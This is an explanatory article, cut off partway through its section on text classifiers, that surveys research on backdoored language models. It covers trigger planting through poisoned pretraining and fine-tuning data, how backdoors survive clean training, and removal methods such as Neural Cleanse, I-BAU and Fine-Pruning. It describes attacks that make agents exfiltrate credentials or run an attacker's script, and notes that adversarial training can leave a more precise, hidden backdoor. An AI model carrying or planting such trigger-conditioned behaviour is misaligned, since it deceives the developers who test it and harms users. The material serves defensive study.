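# Removing Backdoors from Generative Language Models: Simulate-and-Eliminate Methods and Their Limits

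## What is a backdoor in a generative language model, and how does poisoned data plant one?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The model's weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, determine those probabilities. A backdoor is a learned link in the weights that makes the model give an attacker's chosen output, called the target response, when the input contains a trigger, and behave normally otherwise. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a writing style or some other property of the input. Attackers usually plant a backdoor through poisoned data, which consists of training examples they wrote or altered for that purpose.

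*Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a removal method called SANDE, describes a simple example of a backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned two openly available models, Llama2-7b and Qwen1.5-4b, on ordinary instruction data after altering 5% of the examples so that the prompt contained "Current year 2023" and the answer began with "You are stupid". The resulting model answers a question about how to boil an egg normally, but if the prompt also contains "Current year 2023", it begins with the insult and may well then answer the question. The same mechanism could instead make a model put a security hole into generated code or comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

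Researchers evaluate a backdoored model by its attack success rate (ASR) and its utility. ASR is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. It was 99.98% for the Llama2 model that Li and colleagues trained on Stanford Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Utility is performance on ordinary tasks, which they measured with two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and ARC (school science questions). An owner can infer almost nothing about ASR from a good utility score. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a command-line agent run an attacker's command. After pretraining, their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

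In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish backdoors from safety alignment drift, in which further training weakens a model's refusals in general and no trigger is needed. They also note that researchers have moved beyond single odd words as triggers and built backdoors that respond to long templates, to a topic, to the language of the prompt, and to vectors that correspond to no text. A defender who expects the trigger to be a strange string will miss most of these.

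### Where poison can enter

Developers train a modern language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on prompts paired with good answers so that it follows instructions. After that, in preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely.

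Attackers can plant a backdoor at each stage of training. Anyone who can publish on the web has a chance of getting text into the pretraining corpus. Developers often collect fine-tuning data from contractors, crowdworkers or open-source communities, any of whom could slip in altered examples. Whoever supplies the comparisons for preference training can poison them. An attacker can also edit the weights directly, without poisoning any data, and upload the resulting model to a model-sharing site.

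In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that chance for one route, public comment sections. Without posting anything online, they took pages from a recent web crawl, replaced existing comments with their own test text, and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps of a real pretraining pipeline. Of the sampled pages, 3.4% had comments. The inserted text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters for format, language and quality. Together these rates give about 0.13% of pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in the corpus they used for comparison. They also ruled out programmatic advertisements as a route, because the content of these ads does not appear in the plain text that crawlers save.

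### Why training on poisoned data teaches both behaviours

The training objective has no notion of an attacker. Write *x* for a prompt and *y* for the answer that the data pairs with it, *C* for the clean pairs and *P* for the poisoned ones. Training adjusts the weights θ to minimise the language-modelling loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in C}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\sum_{(x,y)\in P}\log p_\theta(y\mid x),$$

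where the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Li and colleagues write this as one sum over all the data, and the optimiser indeed treats it as one. Splitting it only makes visible that the second sum has the same form as the first. Either sum shrinks when the model gives more probability to the answers in the data.

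Although 95% of the examples are clean, the model can make both sums small by using the phrase "Current year 2023" to tell the prompts apart. If it ignored the phrase, the best it could do would be to give the insulting opening a probability of 0.05 on every prompt, which would add −0.05 ln 0.05 − 0.95 ln 0.95, or about 0.2, to the average loss per example. A model that uses the phrase can put the probability near 1 when the phrase is present and near 0 when it is absent, which brings this part of the loss close to zero. The lowest loss therefore comes from a model that has both behaviours and switches between them based on the phrase. Gradient descent, which changes the weights step by step in the direction that lowers the loss, tends to find such a model. Pretraining has no prompts and answers as such, but the arithmetic is the same with *x* as the text so far and *y* as what follows.

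The clean examples also do little to weaken the link between the trigger and the planted behavior, because they don't contain the trigger and so don't directly contradict the link. For each token, training pushes up the score of the token that comes next in the example in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave it. This push is tiny for text the model already predicts well, but nearly as large as possible for an insult after a polite request. A few surprising and mutually consistent examples might therefore affect the model more than their share of the data suggests.

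### How much poison it takes

Earlier work on pretraining had measured the attacker's contribution as a percentage of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data, and found that a backdoor producing gibberish still took hold at 0.001%. Using a percentage is reassuring because it suggests that attackers have to write more as corpora grow. At 0.1%, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens for a corpus of 260 billion.

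Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio that earlier research found made the best use of a compute budget. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, and repeated every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

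Their backdoor makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger string. To measure the effect, they had each model continue 300 test excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how improbable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, with the rise exceeding 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

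"Near-constant" is a fair summary, though the curves differ. Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, published charts with its plain-language account. In these charts, the smallest model ends at a rise of about 240 with 250 documents, while the larger ones reach 400 or more. With 500 documents, all four models finish between roughly 355 and 460.

The finding also held when the backdoor switched the model's language instead of producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, from a checkpoint halfway through, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the ASR followed the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. Besides ASR and clean behaviour, they measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger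 on which the model behaves normally. It stayed high, so the language switch was specific to the attacker's string.

The same was true of fine-tuning. Teaching Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger took about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. For a backdoor that makes GPT-3.5-turbo switch languages, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach an attack success rate above 80%, again across a hundredfold range of clean data. The number is constant only for a given training recipe. In one set of runs, lowering the learning rate (the size of each gradient descent step) raised it from 20 to 90.

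The pretraining backdoors were chosen for convenience. Anthropic explains that gibberish can be measured on a freshly pretrained model, whereas a backdoor that inserts vulnerable code can be measured reliably only after more training. The company leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not show that their pretraining backdoors survive the later stages of training. When they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers, as a small-scale version of safety training, the ASR fell almost to zero. That result somewhat overstates how well the defence works, since the people who wrote the corrective data knew exactly which behaviour to correct.

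Getting 250 documents into a corpus is also more work than writing them. At the inclusion rates that Graf and colleagues consider realistic, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million web pages, which they judge feasible with automated commenting. They also found that when a developer has a model rewrite web text before training, as some now do, the rewriting removes gibberish-style poison but keeps about two thirds of poisoned claims written in natural prose. The figure of 250 was measured with gibberish-style poison, which careful data preparation can partly remove. Nobody has established an equivalent number for the subtler types at this scale.

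### What a defender may have to work with

Removal methods differ mainly in what the defender must know or have access to. A method that works perfectly when the defender knows the trigger may be useless to someone who has only the model.

| What the defender has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The weights | Further training, direct editing, and inspection of activations, the internal numerical states the model computes while processing an input |
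| Some clean data | Clean fine-tuning, and a check that utility survives the repair |
| A clean reference model | Comparing the suspect weights with trustworthy ones, or blending the two |
| The trigger | Training the model to answer triggered prompts normally |
| The target response | Searching for an input that produces it |
| Only a suspicion | Searching for trigger and response together |

Anyone who runs an open model can meet the requirements in the first two rows fairly easily. A customer who uses a model through a company's interface sees only text, or at best token probabilities, and can do little beyond screening inputs and outputs. The fine-tuning survey by Li and colleagues warns that even with clean data, a defence can fail or backfire if its examples of harmful behaviour do not match the attacker's goal.

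A clean reference model is not always available. If the poison was introduced during fine-tuning, the model from before fine-tuning may serve as the reference. In the "Current year 2023" experiment, for example, the original Llama2 and Qwen1.5 were publicly available. If the poison was introduced during pretraining, no earlier clean version exists.

Li and colleagues argue that a backdoor's target response is easier to discover than its trigger. Attackers try to hide the trigger, but the response must do visible damage to serve their purpose, so an owner who notices abnormal answers can identify at least part of it. This is plausible when the response is an insult but less so when it is a subtle flaw in generated code, and it requires someone to have seen the backdoor activate. Li and colleagues test defenders who know both the trigger and the response, only the response, or only the response's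 first token.

### Why not simply train again?

Retraining from scratch would remove the backdoor if the owner could find the poisoned data, but it would take far more computation than repairing the model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model has to be trained on 140 billion tokens, and the developer must then repeat every later stage. The repairs that Li and colleagues tested on Llama2-7b used 10,000 examples of at most 1,024 tokens each, or about 10 million tokens at most. Someone who downloaded the model usually has neither the original corpus nor the hardware to retrain it. Finding 420,000 poisoned tokens among 260 billion is also difficult, and if the search misses them, the new model learns the same backdoor. Poisoned fine-tuning data is easier to deal with because an owner with a trusted base model can redo only the fine-tuning, after removing the bad examples.

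The remaining options work with the model as it is. An owner can try to detect a backdoor, for instance by looking for internal patterns that distinguish poisoned models from clean ones, or by trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for an input that activates the suspected backdoor. Detection alone leaves the model as dangerous as before. An owner can instead filter inputs, rejecting prompts that contain improbable strings or rephrasing prompts to try to break the trigger. This works when the trigger is a nonsense word, but "Current year 2023" is ordinary English, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block many legitimate prompts.

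Removal changes the model's weights so that the trigger no longer has an effect, so nobody has to recognise the trigger when it appears in an input. A removal method must lower the attack success rate (ASR) while preserving utility. Preserving utility limits how the weights can be changed, because the weights that carry the backdoor also carry the model's ordinary abilities.

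## Why do clean fine-tuning and safety training often leave a backdoor in place?

The easiest response to a suspected backdoor is clean fine-tuning, which means further training on examples that contain neither the trigger nor the target response. Developers do this anyway, whether they have just pretrained a model or are adapting someone else's. It doesn't always remove the backdoor, which is why specialised removal methods are needed. Results are mixed, both in the SANDE experiments and elsewhere. Some backdoors disappear, others only weaken, and in one 2026 experiment the ASR rose from 30% to 92% during clean fine-tuning.

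### What a clean example does to a backdoor

Clean fine-tuning minimises the loss only on clean examples, and a backdoored model already does well on those. Removing the backdoor would not lower this loss, so gradient descent has no particular tendency to remove the backdoor. Fine-tuning can still weaken it as a side effect, because triggered and ordinary prompts are processed by the same weights.

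Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, express this side effect as a formula. Let $L_{cl}$ be the loss on clean data and $L_{bd}$ the loss on triggered prompts paired with the target response, so that a low $L_{bd}$ means a strong backdoor. Let $G_{cl}$ and $G_{bd}$ be the gradients of these losses, which point in the direction in which each loss rises fastest as the weights change. One step of clean training at learning rate η moves the weights from θ to θ − η$G_{cl}$. For a small step, the backdoor loss becomes approximately

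$$L_{bd}(\theta-\eta G_{cl})\;\approx\;L_{bd}(\theta)\;-\;\eta\,G_{bd}^{\top}G_{cl}.$$

When the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the product $G_{bd}^{\top}G_{cl}$ is negative, so the clean step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If the gradients are perpendicular, the product is zero and the clean step has no effect on the backdoor. If they point in broadly the same direction, the clean step strengthens the backdoor.

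The formula also suggests why the weakening tends to slow down. As the model fits the clean data better, $G_{cl}$ shrinks, and so does the effect on the backdoor. A tester who looks only at the model's most probable answer will see no change in ASR until another answer becomes more probable than the target response. If the backdoor starts out strong, the target response can lose a lot of probability before that happens.

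Zhan and colleagues tested this on coding agents, which are models whose output a computer runs as commands. They fine-tuned three open models, of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, so that a particular comment in the code made the agent send a file of credentials to an attacker's server. The ASR was 100% in all three. The product of the gradients was also negative in all three, so the formula predicted that clean training would weaken the backdoor. After 3,000 updates on records of agents successfully fixing software bugs, the ASR fell to 8%, 20% and 7%.

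Zhan and colleagues then made variants of one backdoored model that differed in the backdoor's initial strength but had roughly the same gradient alignment. After identical clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 23% for the weakest variants and up to 95% for the strongest. Varying the alignment instead gave a similar but less regular pattern. They caution that the formula describes a single small training step and cannot predict a whole training run. They also show that if an attacker prepares the 7-billion-parameter model with both factors in mind, the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning can be 74%, compared with 20% without this preparation.

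Another 3,100 updates on the same records lowered the remaining 20% to 17%, and a further 800 lowered it to 16%. When the researchers switched to 4,871 records that the model had not seen, the ASR fell to 2%. A shrinking clean gradient would explain this, but the new records also came from failed attempts at fixing bugs, and the researchers trained on them for longer. They also did not establish that the model kept its utility.

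Planting the backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model cut the number of benchmark tasks it could solve from 101 out of 300 to 20. This limits how far the results carry over, because a buyer would have had good reason to reject the model. How much of the backdoor remained also depended heavily on the data. In an earlier version of the experiment, with different and partly overlapping training sets, the same clean fine-tuning procedure left the backdoor in the 3-billion-parameter model at 49% instead of 8%.

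### Why reinforcement learning changes even less

After supervised fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The three models' ASRs barely changed, going from 8%, 20% and 7% to 7%, 20% and 8%. Reinforcement learning corrects a model only for what it does during training. The models never sent the credentials in the 100 clean test cases, which lacked the trigger, so training on ordinary tasks would have nothing to penalise. The learning rate was also at most a hundredth of the one used for fine-tuning. When the researchers placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%, though this is a difference of only six test prompts out of 100.

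Zhan and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier study, *Malice in Agentland* (2025) by Boisvert and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning made agents better at their tasks but left the attack success rate (ASR) essentially unchanged.

### Sleeper Agents and the risk of training against the wrong trigger

The newer studies build on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models and then put the models through safety training. The backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. One type made the model insert vulnerabilities into code. According to Zhan and colleagues, this backdoor stayed active under reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and in one configuration the triggered model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often afterwards.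 Hubinger and colleagues considered noise and improved capability as explanations for the increase. Because they planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, the experiment represents an attacker who controls the model before safety training. It does not show whether a backdoor from a small amount of poisoned web text would last as long.

The *Sleeper Agents* result that matters most for backdoor removal is about adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out a bad behaviour and then trains the model to behave well on them. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) notes in its summary of that paper that this training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour.

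Suppose a backdoor makes a model produce an insult when it sees "Current year 2023", and a search for the trigger finds that "Current year 2022" sometimes produces the insult too. Training the model to respond normally to the 2022 phrase penalizes reacting to both phrases but not reacting only to the exact trigger, so the training can leave a more precise backdoor. A tester who repeats the same search will then find nothing and may conclude that the backdoor is gone. Any method that trains against a stand-in for an unknown trigger runs this risk, unless the stand-in affects the model in the same way as the real trigger.

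### Backdoors from pretraining data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Yiming Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks that poison the web text used for pretraining. The attacks tried to make the model produce gibberish, change its beliefs, comply with harmful requests, or reveal its prompt. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, three of the four still had a measurable effect after supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

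Hu and colleagues took the question through the whole process of building an agent. They pretrained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. Every later stage used clean data:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a mixture of command-line tasks, general instructions and safe answers to harmful requests.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training, on pairs of answers that concerned safety.
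- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each task several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. The tasks were shell commands whose results a program could check.

The target response was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a company's machines. The other was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it.

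The headline success rate of about 92% comes from a generous count. Hu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of roughly 1,000 test prompts and counted a prompt as a success if at least one answer contained the command. They argue that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Counting each answer separately gives a rate about half as high.

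| Model, trigger and way of counting | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, file path, at least one of 32 answers | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| 4B, file path, share of all answers | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| 1.7B, file path, at least one of 32 | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 0.6B, file path, at least one of 32 | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
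| 4B, rare string, at least one of 32 | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

These figures are averages over three training runs with different random seeds, and the runs varied widely. With the file-path trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter models ended between 24.4% and 83.5%.

Clean SFT increased the ASR in every row. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model can't express the backdoor in the agent's conversation format because it hasn't learned that format yet. SFT teaches it the format, and the backdoor then appears. A low ASR early in training therefore doesn't show that a model is clean. DPO and GRPO changed the ASR little after that. Scale may be part of the reason. According to the training times in the paper, pretraining the largest model took about 1,700 GPU-hours, while the three clean stages together took about 100.

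The rare-string backdoor works unevenly across prompts. After GRPO, 1.8% of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers contained the command. If the chance were the same on every prompt, about 44% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. The successes must be concentrated in a minority of prompts, where roughly one answer in six contains the command. A defender who tests a few dozen prompts once each could easily see no successes.

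The result depended heavily on how the poisoned documents presented the link between trigger and command. Some stated it in ordinary prose, while others were transcripts of an assistant responding to the trigger. With the file-path trigger, the prose version gave the 92.7% above, and the transcripts only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose gives the model a belief about what the situation requires, which clean training does not correct, while the transcripts teach a pattern of response that clean conversations overwrite. That is plausible, but it is also possible that the backdoor from the transcripts never carried over to the finished agent, which used a different conversation format, so clean training had little to overwrite. This fits the measurements equally well, since ASR for the transcripts was close to zero at every stage.

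The difference between the two triggers is also hard to interpret. The test prompts with a file path were setup requests, for which downloading and running a script is a natural answer. For the rare string, the researchers used unrelated shell tasks and removed any that involved downloading or installing. Without a trigger, they tested general shell tasks and the rare-string prompts with the string removed, but not setup requests with a different path. Models trained without poison never produced the command, so the poison was responsible, but some of the 92.7% may be a reaction to the kind of request rather than to the path.

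The backdoor was much weaker with fewer poisoned documents. With 2,500, the rare string produced the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single run of the largest model. With 250, which was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, the attack success rate was zero after every clean stage in each configuration that Hu and colleagues tried. An attacker apparently needs far more poisoned documents for a backdoor that lasts through agent training than for one that makes a freshly pretrained model produce gibberish.

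### When clean training does remove the behaviour

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, report nearly the opposite result. They planted their backdoor during SFT in one Llama and three Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The trigger, an ordinary sentence asking for an honest answer, made the models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples was enough for an ASR above 90%. Clean DPO then reduced the ASR to nearly zero in every model. So did clean proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that here used a second model, trained on preference data, to score the answers.

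Both teams took their preference data from HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons between more and less harmful answers. DPO removed the backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues had planted but left the other at 91%, most likely because the preference data dealt directly with only the first backdoor's behaviour. A pair that favours refusing a harmful request is relevant to a triggered prompt that differs from it by one sentence, but has little bearing on which shell command an agent should run. The experiments also differ in when the poison entered, in the models and in the training settings, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

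Sanderson and colleagues describe their backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated. Their evidence comes from also poisoning the preference stage with the same trigger. With PPO, poisoning the preference data alone had almost no effect, but combining it with the earlier SFT poison produced a strong backdoor in the larger models. However, that experiment included no clean training between the two poisoned stages. When the researchers added a clean DPO stage between them, the later poison could no longer restore the backdoor. Clean DPO therefore seems to have done more than hide the backdoor, at least in the Llama model used for this test.

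Training on general text weakens a backdoor more slowly. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining their language-switching models on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell gradually, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Because they had only three such cases, they did not propose a general rule.

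The effect of model size also differs between studies. Backdoor survival rose steadily with size in Hu and colleagues' models, but Zhan and colleagues found that survival was highest in their middle-sized model. Learning rate should matter, since the formula multiplies the whole side effect by it, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect. The type of trigger can matter when the later training plants another backdoor. Huang and colleagues found that planting another backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and that none stayed fully intact when both triggers were of the same general type.

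These results seem to depend mainly on whether the clean data covers the behaviour the attacker planted. An owner who has seen the target response can choose such data, but one who only suspects a backdoor has to guess. A large amount of good training data on other subjects may leave the backdoor almost untouched.

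## How were backdoors removed from classifiers, and what changes when the model generates text?

Eliciting a backdoor and then training it away began with work on classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. Researchers published the basic methods between 2018 and 2022, mostly for image classifiers. Later studies found gaps in several of these methods, so they matter here mainly because they introduced ideas that methods for language models reuse.

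In a typical attack on an image classifier, the attacker stamps a small white square onto some training images and changes their labels to a target label. The trained model then gives that label to any image with the square and classifies other images normally.

### Reconstructing the trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) detects backdoors by measuring the size of the change needed to push every image to a given label. In a clean model, that change is usually large. A backdoor trigger needs to be a small change so that it escapes notice. If a small change is enough for one label and not for the others, that label probably has a backdoor.

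The defender needs the model and some correctly labelled clean images. For a given label $y_t$, the defender searches for a pattern Δ, which is itself an image, and a mask *m*, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel, and where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was. The search solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(y_t,\;f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta)\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\|m\|_1,$$

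where *f* is the model, *X* is the set of clean images and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The loss ℓ is small when the model assigns the altered image to $y_t$. The last term adds up the mask values, so it penalises patterns that cover a lot of the image. The researchers adjusted λ during the search so that the pattern still sent more than 99% of the images to $y_t$.

The defender repeats this search for every label, then checks whether any mask is abnormally small. Suppose a model has seven labels and the mask sizes are 14, 62, 70, 75, 80, 86 and 95. The median is 75. The distances from the median are 61, 13, 5, 0, 5, 11 and 20, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 11. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 16.3, which is comparable to a standard deviation. Each label's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 16.3, so the first label's index is about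 3.7. Neural Cleanse flags labels that have an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median, so it flags only the first label.

In the same example, the test can fail in two ways. If the attacker uses a larger trigger and the first mask has size 45, that mask's index is only 1.8. If the attacker infects three labels and their masks have sizes 14, 15 and 16, while the other four stay at 75, 80, 86 and 95, the median absolute deviation rises to 20. The three indices are then close to 2, with the third just below it. Wang and colleagues saw both effects in a traffic-sign classifier with 43 labels. The test stopped working when the square trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32 image, or when more than eight labels had backdoors.

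The test worked well when a model had one infected label and a smaller trigger. All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues examined had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The test also wrongly flagged some clean labels, including 23 of the 1,283 labels in a face-recognition model. Checking that model took 5.2 hours, or 14.6 seconds per label. Stopping most of the searches early cut the total to 1.3 hours.

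To remove the backdoor, the researchers usually took 10% of the training images, added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of them, kept the correct labels, and trained the model on this set for one pass. They also tried the attacker's real trigger in place of the reconstructed one, and clean images alone, for comparison.

| Model | ASR before | After training with the reconstructed trigger | After training with the real trigger | After training on clean images only |
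|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.1% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% |
| Faces, Trojan Square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Faces, Trojan Watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the first four models, clean training barely weakened the backdoor, while training with the reconstructed trigger weakened it almost as much as training with the real one. The largest loss of ordinary accuracy was 3.6 percentage points. The last two models came from a different attack that uses a trigger designed to excite particular neurons, and clean training alone largely removed their backdoors.

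The reconstructed trigger can look different from the real one. In the two Trojan models, it appeared in a different part of the image and covered less than a sixth of the area. Training against it still worked, but removing neurons did not. Wang and colleagues removed the 30% of neurons in one layer of Trojan Square that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. That trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who has only the reconstructed trigger could measure only the first rate.

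Neural Cleanse also depends on assumptions about the trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that methods of this type assume a trigger that works on inputs from every class. Wang and colleagues could find a backdoor that affected only one class, but only by searching every pair of source and target labels. If several triggers lead to the same label, one search finds only one of them. In a test with nine triggers, three rounds of search and repair were needed to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%.

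The search can also find triggers that nobody planted. In an example from *Pick your Poison* (2023), the reconstructed trigger for the "airplane" class looks like an airplane, and adding it to an image makes the model answer "airplane". The same paper describes searches that get stuck and miss the simple patches the method was designed to find. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) reports that existing methods assumed a fixed pattern in the input and failed to detect other triggers, such as a change in an image's style. Researchers still use Neural Cleanse as a baseline, for example in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026).

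### Searching and repairing at the same time

Neural Cleanse searches first and repairs afterwards. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, combined the two steps in one problem and called their algorithm I-BAU. The defender looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

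The inner part looks for the single perturbation δ that most reduces the model's accuracy when added to all *n* clean images. The outer part adjusts the weights so that even this perturbation does little damage. Like a trigger, δ has to work on every image, whereas ordinary adversarial training finds a new perturbation for each one.

I-BAU doesn't need a list of target labels because it maximises the loss on the correct answer, regardless of which wrong answer the model gives. It can therefore handle attacks on many labels at once, where the outlier test fails. But the defender has to assume that the trigger is a perturbation no larger than *C*, though Zeng and colleagues found that a large bound made no discernible difference to accuracy on clean inputs.

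The obvious method alternates between finding the worst δ and training the model against it. In 20 runs, the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically, and results varied widely between runs. One reason is that the worst δ changes with the weights, but the procedure treats it as fixed while updating them. I-BAU estimates this change with an extra term in the gradient. Zeng and colleagues report that I-BAU ran more than 13 times faster than the most efficient competing method when the attack had a single target label, and that it remained effective with only 100 clean examples.

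### Repairing the model without finding a trigger

Other methods look for differences between how the model processes clean and triggered inputs, without identifying the trigger. The earliest, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), builds on the observation that triggered images activate neurons that are dormant (output zero) on clean images. Fine-tuning on clean data can fail because these dormant neurons do not affect the clean loss, so their weights receive no gradient and do not change.

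The defender runs clean images through the model, records how active each neuron is on average, and removes the least active ones first. Pruning stops when accuracy on clean images has dropped by a set amount, and fine-tuning then recovers some of the lost accuracy. The results varied across three networks:

- For face recognition, Fine-Pruning cut the ASR from 100% to 0%, but so did fine-tuning alone.
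- For spoken digits, it cut the ASR from 77% to 2%, while fine-tuning alone left 44%.
- For traffic signs, it cut the ASR from 99% to 29%, while fine-tuning alone left 92%. Any wrong class counted as a success here, which makes the defender's task harder.

Pruning relies on the backdoor having its own neurons. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can instead train the backdoor into the neurons that process clean inputs, and that pruning then destroys the model's accuracy before it removes the backdoor. The added fine-tuning helps in this case because clean examples activate those neurons. All three networks had neurons that output exactly zero when inactive, and the researchers did not claim that the method would work on other types.

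*Neural Attention Distillation* (NAD; Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) uses two copies of the backdoored model. The defender fine-tunes one copy on a little clean data, then freezes it as the teacher. The other copy, the student, trains on the same data with an extra loss term that makes its internal activity resemble the teacher's. This term is the distance between the two models' attention maps after both are scaled to the same length. "Attention" here means where in the image a layer is most active, not the attention mechanism of a language model. At each position, the map sums the squared activations of all the layer's channels, the parallel feature maps it computes.

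With 5% of the training data, NAD lowered the average attack success rate over six attacks from 99% to 7%. Fine-tuning alone lowered it to 37%. Fine-Pruning lowered it only to 67%, possibly because the last layer of this network had few neurons and the backdoor shared them with ordinary functions. NAD also lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs from 83.5% to 80.8%. With 1% of the data, NAD lowered the attack success rate only to 36%.

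It is not obvious why copying a teacher that still has some of the backdoor should remove more of it than the teacher's own training did. Li and colleagues suggest that the maps pass a gradient to backdoor neurons even when clean images do not activate them. This can't happen when a neuron's output is exactly zero, because the gradient of its square is also zero, but it could when a neuron is weakly active. They also chose the weight of the extra term for each attack. A real defender doesn't know the attack and would have to follow their practical advice to increase the weight until ordinary accuracy falls too far. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, found that NAD still left a noticeable ASR and proposed also comparing the relations between maps from different layers.

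### From images to text classifiers

Text classifiers kept the short list of labels but were often built from a public language model, and this gave defenders something new to work with. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, considered a user who downloads a backdoored classifier that someone made by fine-tuning BERT, an early language model from Google. The user can also download the original BERT, which the researchers assume is clean. Fine-mixing combines the two sets of weights:

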